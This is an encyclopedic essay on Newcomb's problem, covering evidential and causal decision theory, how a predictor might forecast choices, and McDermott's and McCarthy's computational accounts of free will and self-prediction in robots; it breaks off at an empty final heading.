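# Newcomb's problem and self-prediction: can an agent that predicts its own choice choose freely?

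## Newcomb's problem and three ways a choice can be predicted

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in which a person chooses between two options after someone else has predicted the choice and set the payoffs based on that prediction. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers use it mainly to test rules of rational choice. It also bears on free will, because the chooser must decide while believing that someone has very probably predicted the decision correctly. The question of free will gets harder when the chooser can predict the decision too.

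### The boxes and the two arguments

One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take just the second box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the choice, a Predictor forecasts it. The Predictor puts the million in the second box if it expects one-boxing and leaves that box empty if it expects two-boxing. The chooser knows these rules but not the forecast.

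In Nozick's description, the chooser has enormous confidence in the Predictor's powers, after a long run of correct predictions about this chooser and others. Nozick largely wrote Gardner's 1974 magazine column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, where he suggested picturing the Predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology. To close a loophole, he also specified that the second box stays empty if the Predictor expects the chooser to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original. Later writers usually make the $1,000 box transparent, which doesn't change the structure of the problem, so "the opaque box" now means the one that may hold the million.

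| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the Predictor has already made its prediction by the time of the choice, so the million is either in the box or not. If it is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases. In decision theory, an option that does better in every case dominates the other, and the principle of dominance is that one should take the dominant option.

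The argument for one-boxing starts from the Predictor's record. If the chooser takes both boxes, the Predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If the chooser takes one, the million is almost certainly there. Let R be the probability that the Predictor is right, the same for people who take one box and for people who take two. The expected payoffs are then:

- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000
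- Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000

The second line simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff when R × $2,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, or when R is greater than 0.5005. For a Predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, Schmidtz and Wright give expected payoffs of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. At 99 percent, Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) gives $990,000 and $11,000.

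The two arguments conflict even when the Predictor does only very slightly better than a coin, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. (With other sums, the threshold is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one.) This low threshold matters for the question of freedom because many people meet the problem as a story about an infallible or godlike mind, and suspect that the difficulty comes from that. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, relies on the low threshold to argue that someone could stage the problem with ordinary statistical methods.

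The figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the chooser values money in proportion to its amount, so that the second million would be worth as much as the first. The second is that the Predictor is good at recognising each kind of chooser, which Neal includes in his conditions for the problem. A Predictor can be accurate overall without meeting this condition. If 95 people in 100 take both boxes, a Predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 95 percent of the time, but every one-boxer finds an empty box.

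Dominance reasoning can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. This reasoning is wrong because studying makes him more likely to pass. One-boxers think two-boxers make the same mistake.

Nozick replied with a second case. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarly life; T had neither. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but choosing baseball would be a sign that T is his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason. The choice of career is evidence about who his father is but cannot affect it, because that was settled before he was born. Nozick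 argued that if this evidential link is no reason to play baseball, a merely evidential link between act and forecast should not be enough to set dominance aside.

Nozick admitted that the example has a weakness. The man's liking for academic life ought to be as good a sign of the gene as his career would be, and he knows what he likes before he chooses. Choosing baseball would then tell him nothing new about his father. An agent's knowledge of its own leanings can therefore change what its act is evidence for.

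### Two rules for choosing

Evidential decision theory is the rule that one should choose the act that is the best news about the outcome. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who worked it out in the 1960s, weighted the value of each outcome by the probability of the relevant state given the act, written P(state | act), and added up the results. The calculation with R has this form, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box whenever R is above 0.5005. The sum is the same whether the act causes the state or only indicates it. As Kment puts it in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, how choiceworthy an option is depends on its evidential connections to possible outcomes.

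Causal decision theory is the rule that one should do the act whose causal effects one expects to be best. In David Lewis's 1981 version, the chooser lists the ways the things he cares about might depend causally on his act, gives each a probability, and uses these probabilities to average the act's value over the list. The probabilities are the same whichever act he is considering. Suppose he thinks the million is in the box with probability p. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. If he becomes more confident that he will two-box, he should lower p, since the Predictor has probably predicted that choice, but the $1,000 difference remains.

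Critics of causal decision theory usually object that one-boxers leave with more money. Its defenders reply that the situation rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 would have left with nothing had he taken only the opaque box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some add that a person who saw the problem coming would do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational. The dispute remains unsettled. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine about the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Some of these readers appealed to free will, arguing that a decision someone can predict almost with certainty is not a real choice.

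### Determinism and an open future

That objection confuses prediction with determinism. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix one future, whether or not anyone can forecast it. Nozick, in Gardner, held that neither idea implies the other. Events could follow laws that are not recursive, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could compute what happens under them, and then no Predictor could succeed even though the world was determined. Conversely, a being that could see ahead in time might foresee a decision that nothing had caused. An ordinary Predictor that is right 60 or 90 percent of the time gives even less support to determinism, since people can have fairly regular habits without having only one possible future.

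The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes a natural picture of choice as a garden of forking paths, in which one past leads to the present and several possible futures lead away from it. On this view, a person chooses freely only if she could have done something else given the same past. If determinism is true, there is only one path, so nobody could have done otherwise and nobody chooses freely. A related worry is that the causes of her act would lie long before her birth, so she would only pass along their effects and would not be the origin of the act.

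Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be free even if determinism is true. Some compatibilists say that determinism leaves people able to do otherwise, in the relevant sense. Others say that freedom doesn't require this ability. The oldest version of compatibilism, which goes back to Hobbes and Hume, holds that a person acts freely when she does what she wants and nothing stands in her way. This is too simple, since someone in the grip of a psychosis can meet that condition, but it shows why a compatibilist can accept that a predicted choice may be free.

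### A silent forecast, a forecast of oneself, and an announced one

In the standard problem, another party predicts the choice but doesn't reveal the prediction. Neal's conditions make this explicit. The Predictor examines the participant and fills the boxes before the participant goes into a separate room to decide, with unlimited time, paper and pencil. The participant knows everything about the arrangement except the prediction, and is free to reconsider. Neal uses "free" in its ordinary sense, which need not imply that determinism is false. Because the participant deliberates without knowing the prediction, the problem raises the old question of whether a choice can be free if earlier facts were enough for someone to know it in advance.

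In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argued that one-boxers and two-boxers mean different things when they call the chooser free. One-boxers assume that the chooser sets the probability of each act, and the Predictor sets how closely the forecast matches the act. Two-boxers assume that the chooser picks an act independently of the forecast. Wolpert and Benford proved that the two descriptions cannot both hold in general. For instance, if a chooser takes both boxes with probability three quarters regardless of the forecast, no Predictor can predict that chooser perfectly. They concluded that the paradox disappears once one specifies which game the chooser and Predictor are playing.

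Neal rejects this, and he seems to be right. Wolpert and Benford describe the two-boxer's view in a way that removes the Predictor's skill, and without that skill there is no Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can accept that the choice and the forecast are correlated; he denies only that the choice causes the forecast. We can still take from their argument a distinction between being free to take either option and making a choice that is statistically independent of the forecast. Anyone who faces a skilled Predictor lacks that independence, but it would take a further argument to show that freedom requires it.

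In self-prediction, the agent itself forms a belief, certain or merely probable, about which option it will take. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) contrasts this with deciding. Both give a person a view of her own future, but she bases a prediction on evidence of what is likely and a decision on her reasons for acting. In the paper's example, neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control a volunteer's thoughts, and tell her that they will send her for a walk around campus at lunchtime. She believes them and predicts that she will go, even though she may not have considered the reasons for or against going.

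Most self-prediction involves no chip, and the two attitudes then interfere with each other. Some of the magazine's readers planned for the case in which the Predictor makes its forecast after they have begun to think. They would try to decide on one box, so that the Predictor would detect this, and hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they gave the Predictor too little credit. They also overlooked their own self-knowledge. A person who expects to switch at the end knows this while making the "decision", so it is doubtful that she has decided on one box at all. The question about freedom here is whether an agent can, from its own point of view, treat several options as open while it already believes which one it will take. This question would arise even without a Predictor or boxes.

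Telling the agent the forecast before it acts changes the problem again. Nozick imagined that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that somebody has been looking into it for a week. That person knows what the Predictor did, but this seems to make no difference to what the chooser should do. If the transparent side faced the chooser instead, the chooser would learn the forecast by seeing whether the million was there. Schmidtz and Wright say that they would then take both boxes, even if they would have taken only one when all they knew was that one-boxers had done better on average.

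An agent that knows the prediction can use it as a reason, including a reason to do the opposite. The question about freedom then becomes whether the agent can always defy an announced prediction, and whether a Predictor who must announce its predictions can still be right.

The difficulty also arises in everyday forecasts of crowds. Suppose 9,000 people would go to a beach on Sunday if they heard no forecast, and for every 1,000 visitors the local radio predicts, 500 people stay home. If the radio predicts 9,000, only 4,500 turn up, and the forecast fails because people believed it. If it predicts 4,500, 6,750 turn up. But if it predicts 6,000, 3,000 stay home and 6,000 turn up. That number is a fixed point, a prediction that still comes true when people believe it.

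A forecaster can settle on a middle figure for thousands of bathers, but a single choice between one box and two has no middle option. If the chooser takes both boxes whatever the announcement, "two boxes" is a fixed point. But if he always does the reverse of what he hears, there is no fixed point, and no announcement to him can be correct, however much the Predictor knows about him.

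## How a predictor could know what someone will choose

Most versions of Newcomb's problem don't explain how the Predictor makes its forecast, and some philosophers doubt that any method could work. Arif Ahmed called the situation science-fictional and held that no real person will ever face it. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez asked for a fully described decision problem that meets Newcomb's conditions, with a convincing explanation of how a rational chooser could come to believe what the problem requires about the link between her choice and the forecast. Neal takes up this challenge in his 2026 paper. Whether she can reasonably hold those beliefs depends on where the Predictor gets its knowledge: from statistics about similar people, from a trait that shapes both her choice and the forecast, from measurements of her brain, or from a simulation of her thinking.

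### Statistics about similar people

In Neal's answer to Bermúdez, the Predictor needs no future technology. It sorts people into categories by things it can observe, such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It then finds out how often people in each category take one box. Groups of people differ in almost every other habit, so it would be odd if they didn't differ in this one.

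In one of his examples, 80 percent of the population belong to a category where 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to one where 55 percent do. If the Predictor forecasts whatever most people in each category choose, it is right about 89 percent of two-boxers but only 73 percent of one-boxers. To do equally well with both, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. It is then right about 77 percent of each group, far above the 50.05 percent threshold.

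Collecting the data is harder, because people's answers to a hypothetical question often differ from what they do when the money is real. Neal's Predictor therefore falsely tells a large sample of people that they face a genuine Newcomb problem with a Predictor of a certain accuracy, bribes others to pose as satisfied past participants, and watches what the sample does. If these people prove less predictable than it claimed, it claims a lower accuracy to a new sample, and repeats this until the claim matches the accuracy the data allow. It may still have to fake some evidence for a while, but later participants have true beliefs about its accuracy and good grounds for them. Neal admits that the process could end at an accuracy of one half, which would leave no Newcomb problem, but he thinks this unlikely.

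Nobody has carried out the scheme. The nearest thing to a measurement is an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. Their 40 participants first answered several dozen questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The experimenters then offered them a Newcomb choice and told them that a program from MIT had already predicted it from their earlier answers. Sixty-five percent took one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that, applied to the earlier answers, would have correctly identified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. With 20 points in one box and either 250 or nothing in the other, 54 percent accuracy would have been enough for the two decision theories to recommend different choices.

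These figures are probably too high. As Neal points out, Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people they scored it on, so it would very likely do worse with new people. The stakes were only about a dollar, and the whole session took about 40 minutes. The experiment is some evidence that quick, low-stakes choices are predictable from earlier answers, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who spends an afternoon on the problem with a million dollars at stake.

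### What the participant should believe about the accuracy

A Predictor can have a good record with the public and still predict one particular person poorly. Neal therefore requires that the participant, given everything she knows about herself and how her deliberation is going, still thinks the forecast has probability R of being correct whichever option she takes.

A contestant may know so much about how the Predictor works that her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. Neal borrows a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the Predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that almost all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses.

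For a participant who doesn't know her own category, the forecast is correct with probability exactly R. Such ignorance is realistic if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. In the intermediate case, a participant knows her category but has little idea how people in it choose, so her own choice is evidence about how they choose. If she takes one box, one-boxing is probably more common in her category than she had assumed, and the Predictor is more likely to have forecast it.

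Neal calculated how strong this clue is for a Predictor with R = 0.7 and a participant who begins with no opinion about how either of two categories behaves. If the categories are the same size, she should give the forecast a 0.7 probability of being right. If one category holds 80 percent of the population, the probability is 0.717 for its members and 0.631 for everyone else. Strong opinions about one's own category can lower this probability further. In the worst case he reports, a member of the smaller category who takes both boxes should give a probability of only 0.287 that the Predictor foresaw it.

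Participants also know things about themselves that the Predictor does not, such as, in Neal's example, whether they have read Nozick's paper and got a headache while deliberating. In one calculation, a participant who knows that only one person in five shares her private characteristic should lower her estimate from 0.7 to 0.562, which is still high enough for an evidential decision theorist to take one box. Private knowledge poses a more serious problem if, halfway through deliberating, she thinks of an argument for two-boxing that strikes her as clever and unusual. She may then doubt that a Predictor who knows only her category could have taken it into account.

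Further thought can break the correlation only if it is unusual. The people in the Predictor's sample also had plenty of time to deliberate, and many of them will have changed their minds, so the statistics already include the effects of ordinary reconsideration. Neal adds that the Predictor can protect its accuracy by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that a trait rare in the population is common within the category.

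Neal's account seems to meet Bermúdez's challenge as worded, since Bermúdez asked for a description and an explanation. Neal is almost certain that a Predictor could achieve the overall accuracy, but he is more cautious about whether participants would hold the required beliefs. His exact results depend on the participant having no reason to think that her category or her private traits set her apart, but real people know a great deal about themselves. He says that his argument only needs a case that is easy to imagine. It is still an open question whether many thoughtful people would hold the required beliefs if they were actually in the room.

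### Traits behind both the choice and the forecast

If a category predicts choices, something must connect the two, usually a common cause such as an upbringing or a gene that influences both what a person does and the evidence the Predictor uses. Neal argues through a series of simpler cases that a participant facing this kind of Predictor should take both boxes.

Neal begins with the smoking lesion, a standard example with the same structure as Nozick's case of the inherited disease. Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion. As far as he knows, everyone agrees that she should smoke. An evidential decision theorist can agree if the lesion works by giving people a desire to smoke, since Susan can notice the desire before she acts, just as Nozick's man can notice his liking for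 academic life.

Neal then changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, and the lesion affects which rule people use to make decisions. Susan's desire to smoke is now no evidence that she has the lesion, but her decision is. Neal thinks that she should still smoke, although evidential decision theory now seems to advise against it. Ahmed has argued that such a case is absurd, because the lesion would also have to cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and their decision rule could not explain that. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that rational people all use the correct rule, whether or not they have the lesion. Neal replies to Ahmed that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation, and to Eells that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows how easily careful people get decision theory wrong.

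In an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the Predictor makes one forecast for an entire population and fills everyone's opaque box if most members of the population are one-boxers. Participants know that the majority is, say, 80 percent, but not which choice it makes. A typical participant who takes one box should think there is an 80 percent chance that one-boxers are the majority and that the million is there. An evidential decision theorist would therefore take one box. But every opaque box has the same contents, so each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than each one-boxer, and one-boxers can't defend their choice by saying that it makes people richer. Neal thinks that deciding whether to vote in a large election has the same structure, because one person's vote is a sign of how similar people will behave but has almost no effect on the result.

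Neal treats the standard problem as the same kind of case with many more hidden causes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading. The participant doesn't know which of these differences affect the choice, or which of them the Predictor uses. Neal argues that she would clearly take both boxes if she knew every causal link, whatever those links were, so she should take both without knowing them. The philosopher John Pollock made a similar point about a single gene. If you would take both boxes whichever variant a $500 test revealed, you should skip the test and take both boxes now.

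Ahmed rejects this last step, and much of the disagreement depends on it. He says that before the test, the participant's act is a sign of what is in the box, but after the test it no longer is. These are two different decision problems and may have different answers. Neal's reasoning will persuade anyone who already thinks that only causal links should matter to a choice. It presents awkward cases for people who think that evidence matters in its own right, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

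Pollock also suggested that if the Predictor's cue is reliable enough even for people who deliberate rationally, their choices are not really voluntary. Neal objects that a trait that forced the choice would do so whether or not a Predictor used it to make a forecast.

### Measuring the brain

Crude brain measurements, such as volume, only give the Predictor more categories for sorting people. A much more detailed description of one brain will match nobody else's, which leaves the Predictor with no similar people to learn from. Neal argues that such detail helps only if the Predictor understands how brains produce decisions and can work out what this one will do.

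An easier method would be to detect the decision just before the chooser becomes aware of it. In 2013 Peter Slezak suggested doing this with an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, using a signal that shows a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before awareness. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between forecast and choice. A signal that late shows at most how the participant's deliberation ended, so it can't help forecast her choice before she spends an hour working through the arguments with pencil and paper.

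A few philosophers deny that this later hour matters. Wolfgang Spohn holds that thinking about the problem only brings out a view the person already had, so that in effect she decided before the forecast. Neal answers that people do sometimes reconsider a view and reach a very different conclusion. This surely happens, but a Predictor with enough information might foresee the change of mind.

One variant, which Ahmed devised, shows how further thought can defeat a Predictor that relies on categories. In "Newcomb insurance", the opaque box holds $100 or nothing and the other box is empty. After choosing, the participant must also bet on the Predictor. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Suppose she follows causal decision theory and plans both steps together. Two plans survive, both of which end with a bet that the Predictor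 was wrong:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the Predictor was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that the Predictor was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Neal imagines a person who keeps changing her mind. If she thinks the Predictor expected her to take one box, she leans towards taking both. But as she leans that way, she becomes more confident that it expected her to take both, and taking one looks better. Leaning towards one box then makes her more confident that it expected one-boxing, and she switches again. She presses a button to change her provisional choice each time, until a hidden timer runs out. Her final choice depends on the timing of her last few presses, which a stray thought about dinner could change. He concludes that no Predictor using categories could forecast such a person's choice even 80 percent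 of the time, and that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could do it.

### Simulating the chooser

The same conclusion holds for the standard problem if the Predictor must almost always be right. Neal thinks that a Predictor with, say, 99.99 percent accuracy must simulate the participant's thoughts and the room she sits in, since her choice may depend on whether she recalls a particular memory or her pencil breaks.

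In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further, arguing that a Predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the person. This is because someone's answer to Newcomb's problem may draw on anything they remember or believe, so reliably forecasting it could require all of that information. He called the task "you-complete", after the term in complexity theory for a problem whose solution method would also solve every other problem in its class. On his view, anyone who wants to treat the choice as free must then think of two choosers, the original and the copy, who share the same interests and are "tethered together".

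Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, had already used the same idea to argue for taking one box. If a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious, a participant who knows that the Predictor uses such a simulation cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the Predictor has not yet filled the boxes, and her choice determines what goes into them. She therefore has a causal reason to take one box. Nozick's example of a friend who can see into the boxes no longer supports taking both, because the simulation may not include the friend, and a friend who understood the situation would recommend taking one.

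In the 2026 paper, Neal gives the participant an even chance of being the original or the simulation, and assumes that she wants the original to have the money either way. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it gains the original $1,000,000. The average gain is $499,500, whatever the value of R. Taking one box is better whenever the probability that she is the simulation is above about one in a thousand. Causal and evidential decision theory then agree, so what a causal decision theorist should do depends on how the Predictor works.

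The participant cannot outwit this Predictor by thinking further, because the simulation has the same further thoughts. Neal describes an exception, in which the Predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If the participant and the simulations can all randomise with the same probabilities, her best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns on average eight cents more than the million she would get by always taking one box.

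### Objections to the copy and to the simulated chooser

By Neal's own categories, the claim about copies does not cover every Predictor. One that is right 70 or 80 percent of the time needs nothing like a copy, and it is accurate enough for a Newcomb problem. Some people may be easy to predict even reliably. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, which discusses free will, one reader pointed out that if every rational person accepted Aaronson's argument, everybody would take one box and anyone could pose as a Predictor. Aaronson replied that Predictors would then grow lazy and always put in the million, which would tempt people to take both boxes until the Predictors became careful again. He expected the population to settle into a stable mixture of one-boxers and two-boxers. His reply answers the worry about whole populations, but it does not show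 that predicting a person with firm and well-known views requires a copy of her.

Other readers proposed ways to beat the simulation. A chooser could flip a coin, or consult fresh astronomical data just before choosing, so that the Predictor would have to simulate far more than one person. In Neal's version, the room is isolated, which keeps out the astronomical data, and the Predictor simulates everything in it, including the coin. Quantum theory does not allow anyone to duplicate an unknown physical state without disturbing it, so a perfect copy of a brain is impossible even in principle. Nobody knows whether a rougher copy would choose the same way, though Neal guesses that for some people it often wouldn't. An operator can, however, make an exact copy of a program on an ordinary digital computer and run the copy faster in the same artificial surroundings.

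The argument that the chooser might be the simulation also depends on the simulation being conscious. Neal accepts that if it isn't, a participant who knows she is conscious knows she is the original, and his causal reason for taking one box disappears. He also accepts that someone could refuse to call the case a Newcomb problem, since the participant is no longer sure that the boxes were filled before her choice. He says that on that reading, no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect Predictor is possible.

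A simulated chooser who cares nothing for the original has no reason to act for the original's benefit, since she will probably cease to exist once she has decided. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are almost identical to the original's and who never learns which of the two she is. Aaronson also assumed that the two share goals, but when a reader pressed him he noticed a conflict with a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr Evil hears that an exact replica of him exists and will be punished unless it surrenders. The argument that Dr Evil should surrender, in case he is the replica, works only if the replica cares about its own fate. Aaronson conceded that one can't accept both solutions without finding a relevant difference between the cases. He suggested that the replica's interests are clear in Elga's story, whereas Newcomb's problem specifies only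 the original's.

Neal says that without a better understanding of consciousness, it is hard to know whether a model of someone's thinking could be far more detailed than any set of categories and still not be conscious. A Predictor using such a model could make very accurate forecasts, yet the participant would have no reason to wonder whether she was the model.

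## The robot beside the bomb, and the same robot before Newcomb's boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a Predictor forecasts an agent's choice from outside. An agent that plans ahead also has to predict some of its own choices, because what happens to it depends partly on what it does. The artificial-intelligence researcher Drew McDermott based a theory of free will on this fact in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001). In his example, which has no Predictor or prizes, a robot forecasts its own future and changes its plans because of the forecast.

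### The lit fuse

The robot predicts what will happen next using a causal model, like the ones engineers use in simulations. The model covers the robot's current situation, so it has to include the robot, which it represents with the symbol R. When the robot detects an object, it records that R knows the object is present. When it has a tentative list of orders for its motors, it assumes in its forecasts that R will carry them out. This is all McDermott means by including the robot in the model; he doesn't mean that it has a sense of self. R and everything the model links to it make up the robot's self-model, the part of an agent's model of the world that represents the agent.

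The robot is standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse, and the story then goes as follows:

1. The robot detects the bomb, so its model now contains R standing next to B, a bomb with a lit fuse.
2. The model predicts that B will explode.
3. Nothing on the robot's current list of actions would move it, so the model predicts that R will be destroyed.
4. The robot has a standing order to avoid damage. Whenever its model predicts damage, it must discard its list of actions and look for actions that would protect it.
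5. It finds that leaving the room would protect it, and it rolls away.

The forecast of destruction is tentative because it depends on the robot's plan to stay where it is. An order from the robot's owner could change that plan. In this case the forecast itself changes the plan, which makes the forecast false. Unlike the radio's forecast of 6,000 bathers, "R will be destroyed" is not a fixed point.

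### Why the robot treats its own act as open

An observer can explain everything the robot does as caused by events. Perception leads to a tentative forecast, and the forecast leads to a new plan. McDermott claims that the robot cannot represent this causal chain accurately in its own model. The model makes the forecast, so to represent that step it would have to include a complete model of itself, which he calls incoherent.

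He considers two ways the robot might get around this. It might reason that since R is a robot, a good way to predict R is to simulate it on a faster processor. But at some point the simulated R will also look for a faster processor, and the simulation can't run that part fast enough. The robot might instead read R's program listing, but it will eventually reach the instruction to read R's listing.

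According to McDermott, the robot can conclude only that R will be destroyed if it doesn't roll away and will survive if it does. That is enough to make the robot roll away. The robot must therefore model itself differently from other objects. It can treat their behaviour as caused, but it must treat its own as "still being solved for". This is a requirement of sensible design, because a planner without this distinction would be useless for controlling behaviour, and evolution would be unlikely to produce such a planner.

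McDermott had proposed the idea in 1988, in a long debate about free will on an electronic bulletin for AI researchers. A reply in AIList Digest's *More Free Will* (1988) quotes him as saying that such a system must flag the symbol for itself as "a singularity with respect to causality". The exemption applies only to the causes of R's acts, because the robot needs their effects in its model to work out that rolling away would save it.

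His follow-up post, in AIList Digest's *Still More Free Will* (1988), adds a case that doesn't depend on any regress. R sees another robot, C, go up to the bomb. R is supposed to save other robots when it can, but it knows that C understands bombs and has plenty of time to get away. R reasons soundly that C will be fine, and does nothing. But if R is the one beside the bomb and decides it need do nothing because it understands bombs and has plenty of time, it will be blown up.

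R had good evidence that it would save itself, and the forecast would probably have come true if R had not relied on it. R's mistake was to use the forecast instead of making a decision. McDermott explains that R's task was to help determine its own behaviour, not to deduce it. An agent can make this mistake even if it can easily model itself, so the case supports his view that an agent must treat its choice as open, whether or not the argument about complete self-models succeeds.

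### McDermott's definition of free will

McDermott then defines a system as having free will if and only if the causal models it uses to make decisions mark the symbols for the system itself as exempt from causality. By this definition people have free will, and he thinks many mammals probably do too. He expects borderline cases among animals with rudimentary causal models. For some of them, the question of what causes their own acts may never arise, so they would have no belief about it.

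The AIList Digest post describes how little a system needs to have free will, and it doesn't have to be conscious or moral. McDermott's example is a program that schedules the movement of goods in and out of a warehouse. The program takes other agents' shipment schedules as given and selects its own shipments to fit around them. McDermott calls this rudimentary free will. He calls it full free will if the program also notices the difference between boxes that someone else will move and boxes whose movement depends on its own decisions.

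Andrew Gelsey, another participant in the debate, had pointed out that a robot need not simulate several courses of action to decide. For example, it could work out how hard to hit a billiard ball by solving an equation. McDermott replied that such a robot treats the force as the independent variable in the equation, and that it is free if it notices and understands this asymmetry.

On this account, people lose their freedom when they stop believing that their decisions depend on their deliberations. Someone who has fallen out of an aeroplane without a parachute can debate whether to go up or down, but knows that the debate has no effect. McDermott's other example is an alcoholic who goes through the motions of deciding whether to drink. He remembers that he has decided to drink every previous morning, expects to do the same today, and concludes that he might as well have a drink now. He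 has come to see drinking as similar to breathing, which he can postpone only for so long. McDermott allows that the alcoholic's belief that he is powerless may be a delusion, but a self-fulfilling one.

The alcoholic makes the same mistake that R makes when R reasons about itself as though it were C. Both have good evidence for a forecast about themselves, and both use that forecast in place of a decision. R's forecast becomes false when R relies on it, while the alcoholic's comes true. So an agent can be wrong to treat its choice as settled even when its self-prediction is well supported and correct.

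### Is this only a belief in freedom?

McDermott expects readers to object that he has equated free will with a belief in free will. By the same method, one could define divinity as the belief that one is God, which would make anyone with that delusion divine. He replies that the belief he means is a free agent's belief that it is exempt from causal laws. Defining free will as a belief in free will would be vacuous.

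This reply shows that the definition isn't circular, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The divinity example works partly because the deluded person's belief is false. The robot's belief that it is exempt from causal laws is also false, since McDermott says that events cause everything it does. He also comes close to the position he rejects when he writes that the alcoholic "no longer believes in his freedom, and he has thereby lost it."

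He accepts that his definition may seem disappointing, because it has no obvious connection with autonomy, morality or the worth of the individual. But he thinks any other kind of free will is unlikely to exist. Randomness in physics is not freedom, and it is hard to say what it means that a decision "might have been otherwise". He would rather explain why introspection makes people so certain that they are free. He adds that his theory doesn't change how he thinks about his own actions, because any statement about what we should do assumes that we can make decisions.

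*Hardwired Freedom* (Lenart 2007) concludes that McDermott explains an illusory belief in free will but does not account for metaphysical freedom. That seems right if the belief is that one is exempt from causal laws. But McDermott's robot needs to believe only that what it does depends on how its deliberation turns out, and that it can't replace deliberating with a forecast of the result. Both beliefs are true, and they are compatible with believing that its deliberation has causes. Later in the chapter, McDermott allows that a robot may believe that everything it does is caused and will still need reasons for its choices.

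This weaker belief may also help make sense of a claim in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022). The paper holds that a deterministic entity in a deterministic world cannot have free will as people usually understand it, yet can "rightly and firmly believe" in its own free will. That belief can be right only if free will here means something weaker than exemption from causes.

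### McCarthy's chooser without a self-model

Another AI researcher, John McCarthy, gave an account of free will that requires no beliefs about oneself. His *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) divides a decision into two parts. The agent first works out which actions are possible and what each would lead to, using a non-deterministic theory, which doesn't specify which action will occur. A deterministic rule then selects the action with the consequences the agent prefers. In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" has one action that would leave him with $2 million and another that would leave him with $1 million, and he prefers more wealth. He will therefore take the $2 million, but the calculation requires treating the other action as one he could perform.

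Chess programs have free will in this sense, because they compare the consequences of different moves. A program that looks up its moves in a table doesn't, even if it makes the same moves, so the test depends on a system's internal structure as well as its behaviour. McCarthy thinks almost no animal behaviour passes this test. McCarthy (2000) had already argued that free will comes in degrees and kinds, and that engineers will have to design it into useful robots.

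The charge that McDermott faced doesn't apply to McCarthy, whose agent need not believe that it is free or even know that it has choices. However, his agent doesn't predict which action it will choose, so the theory doesn't cover agents that do. It does suggest an answer to Newcomb's problem. McCarthy's formula works out the result of every action from the same present situation. If that situation includes the contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

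### What a program can know about itself

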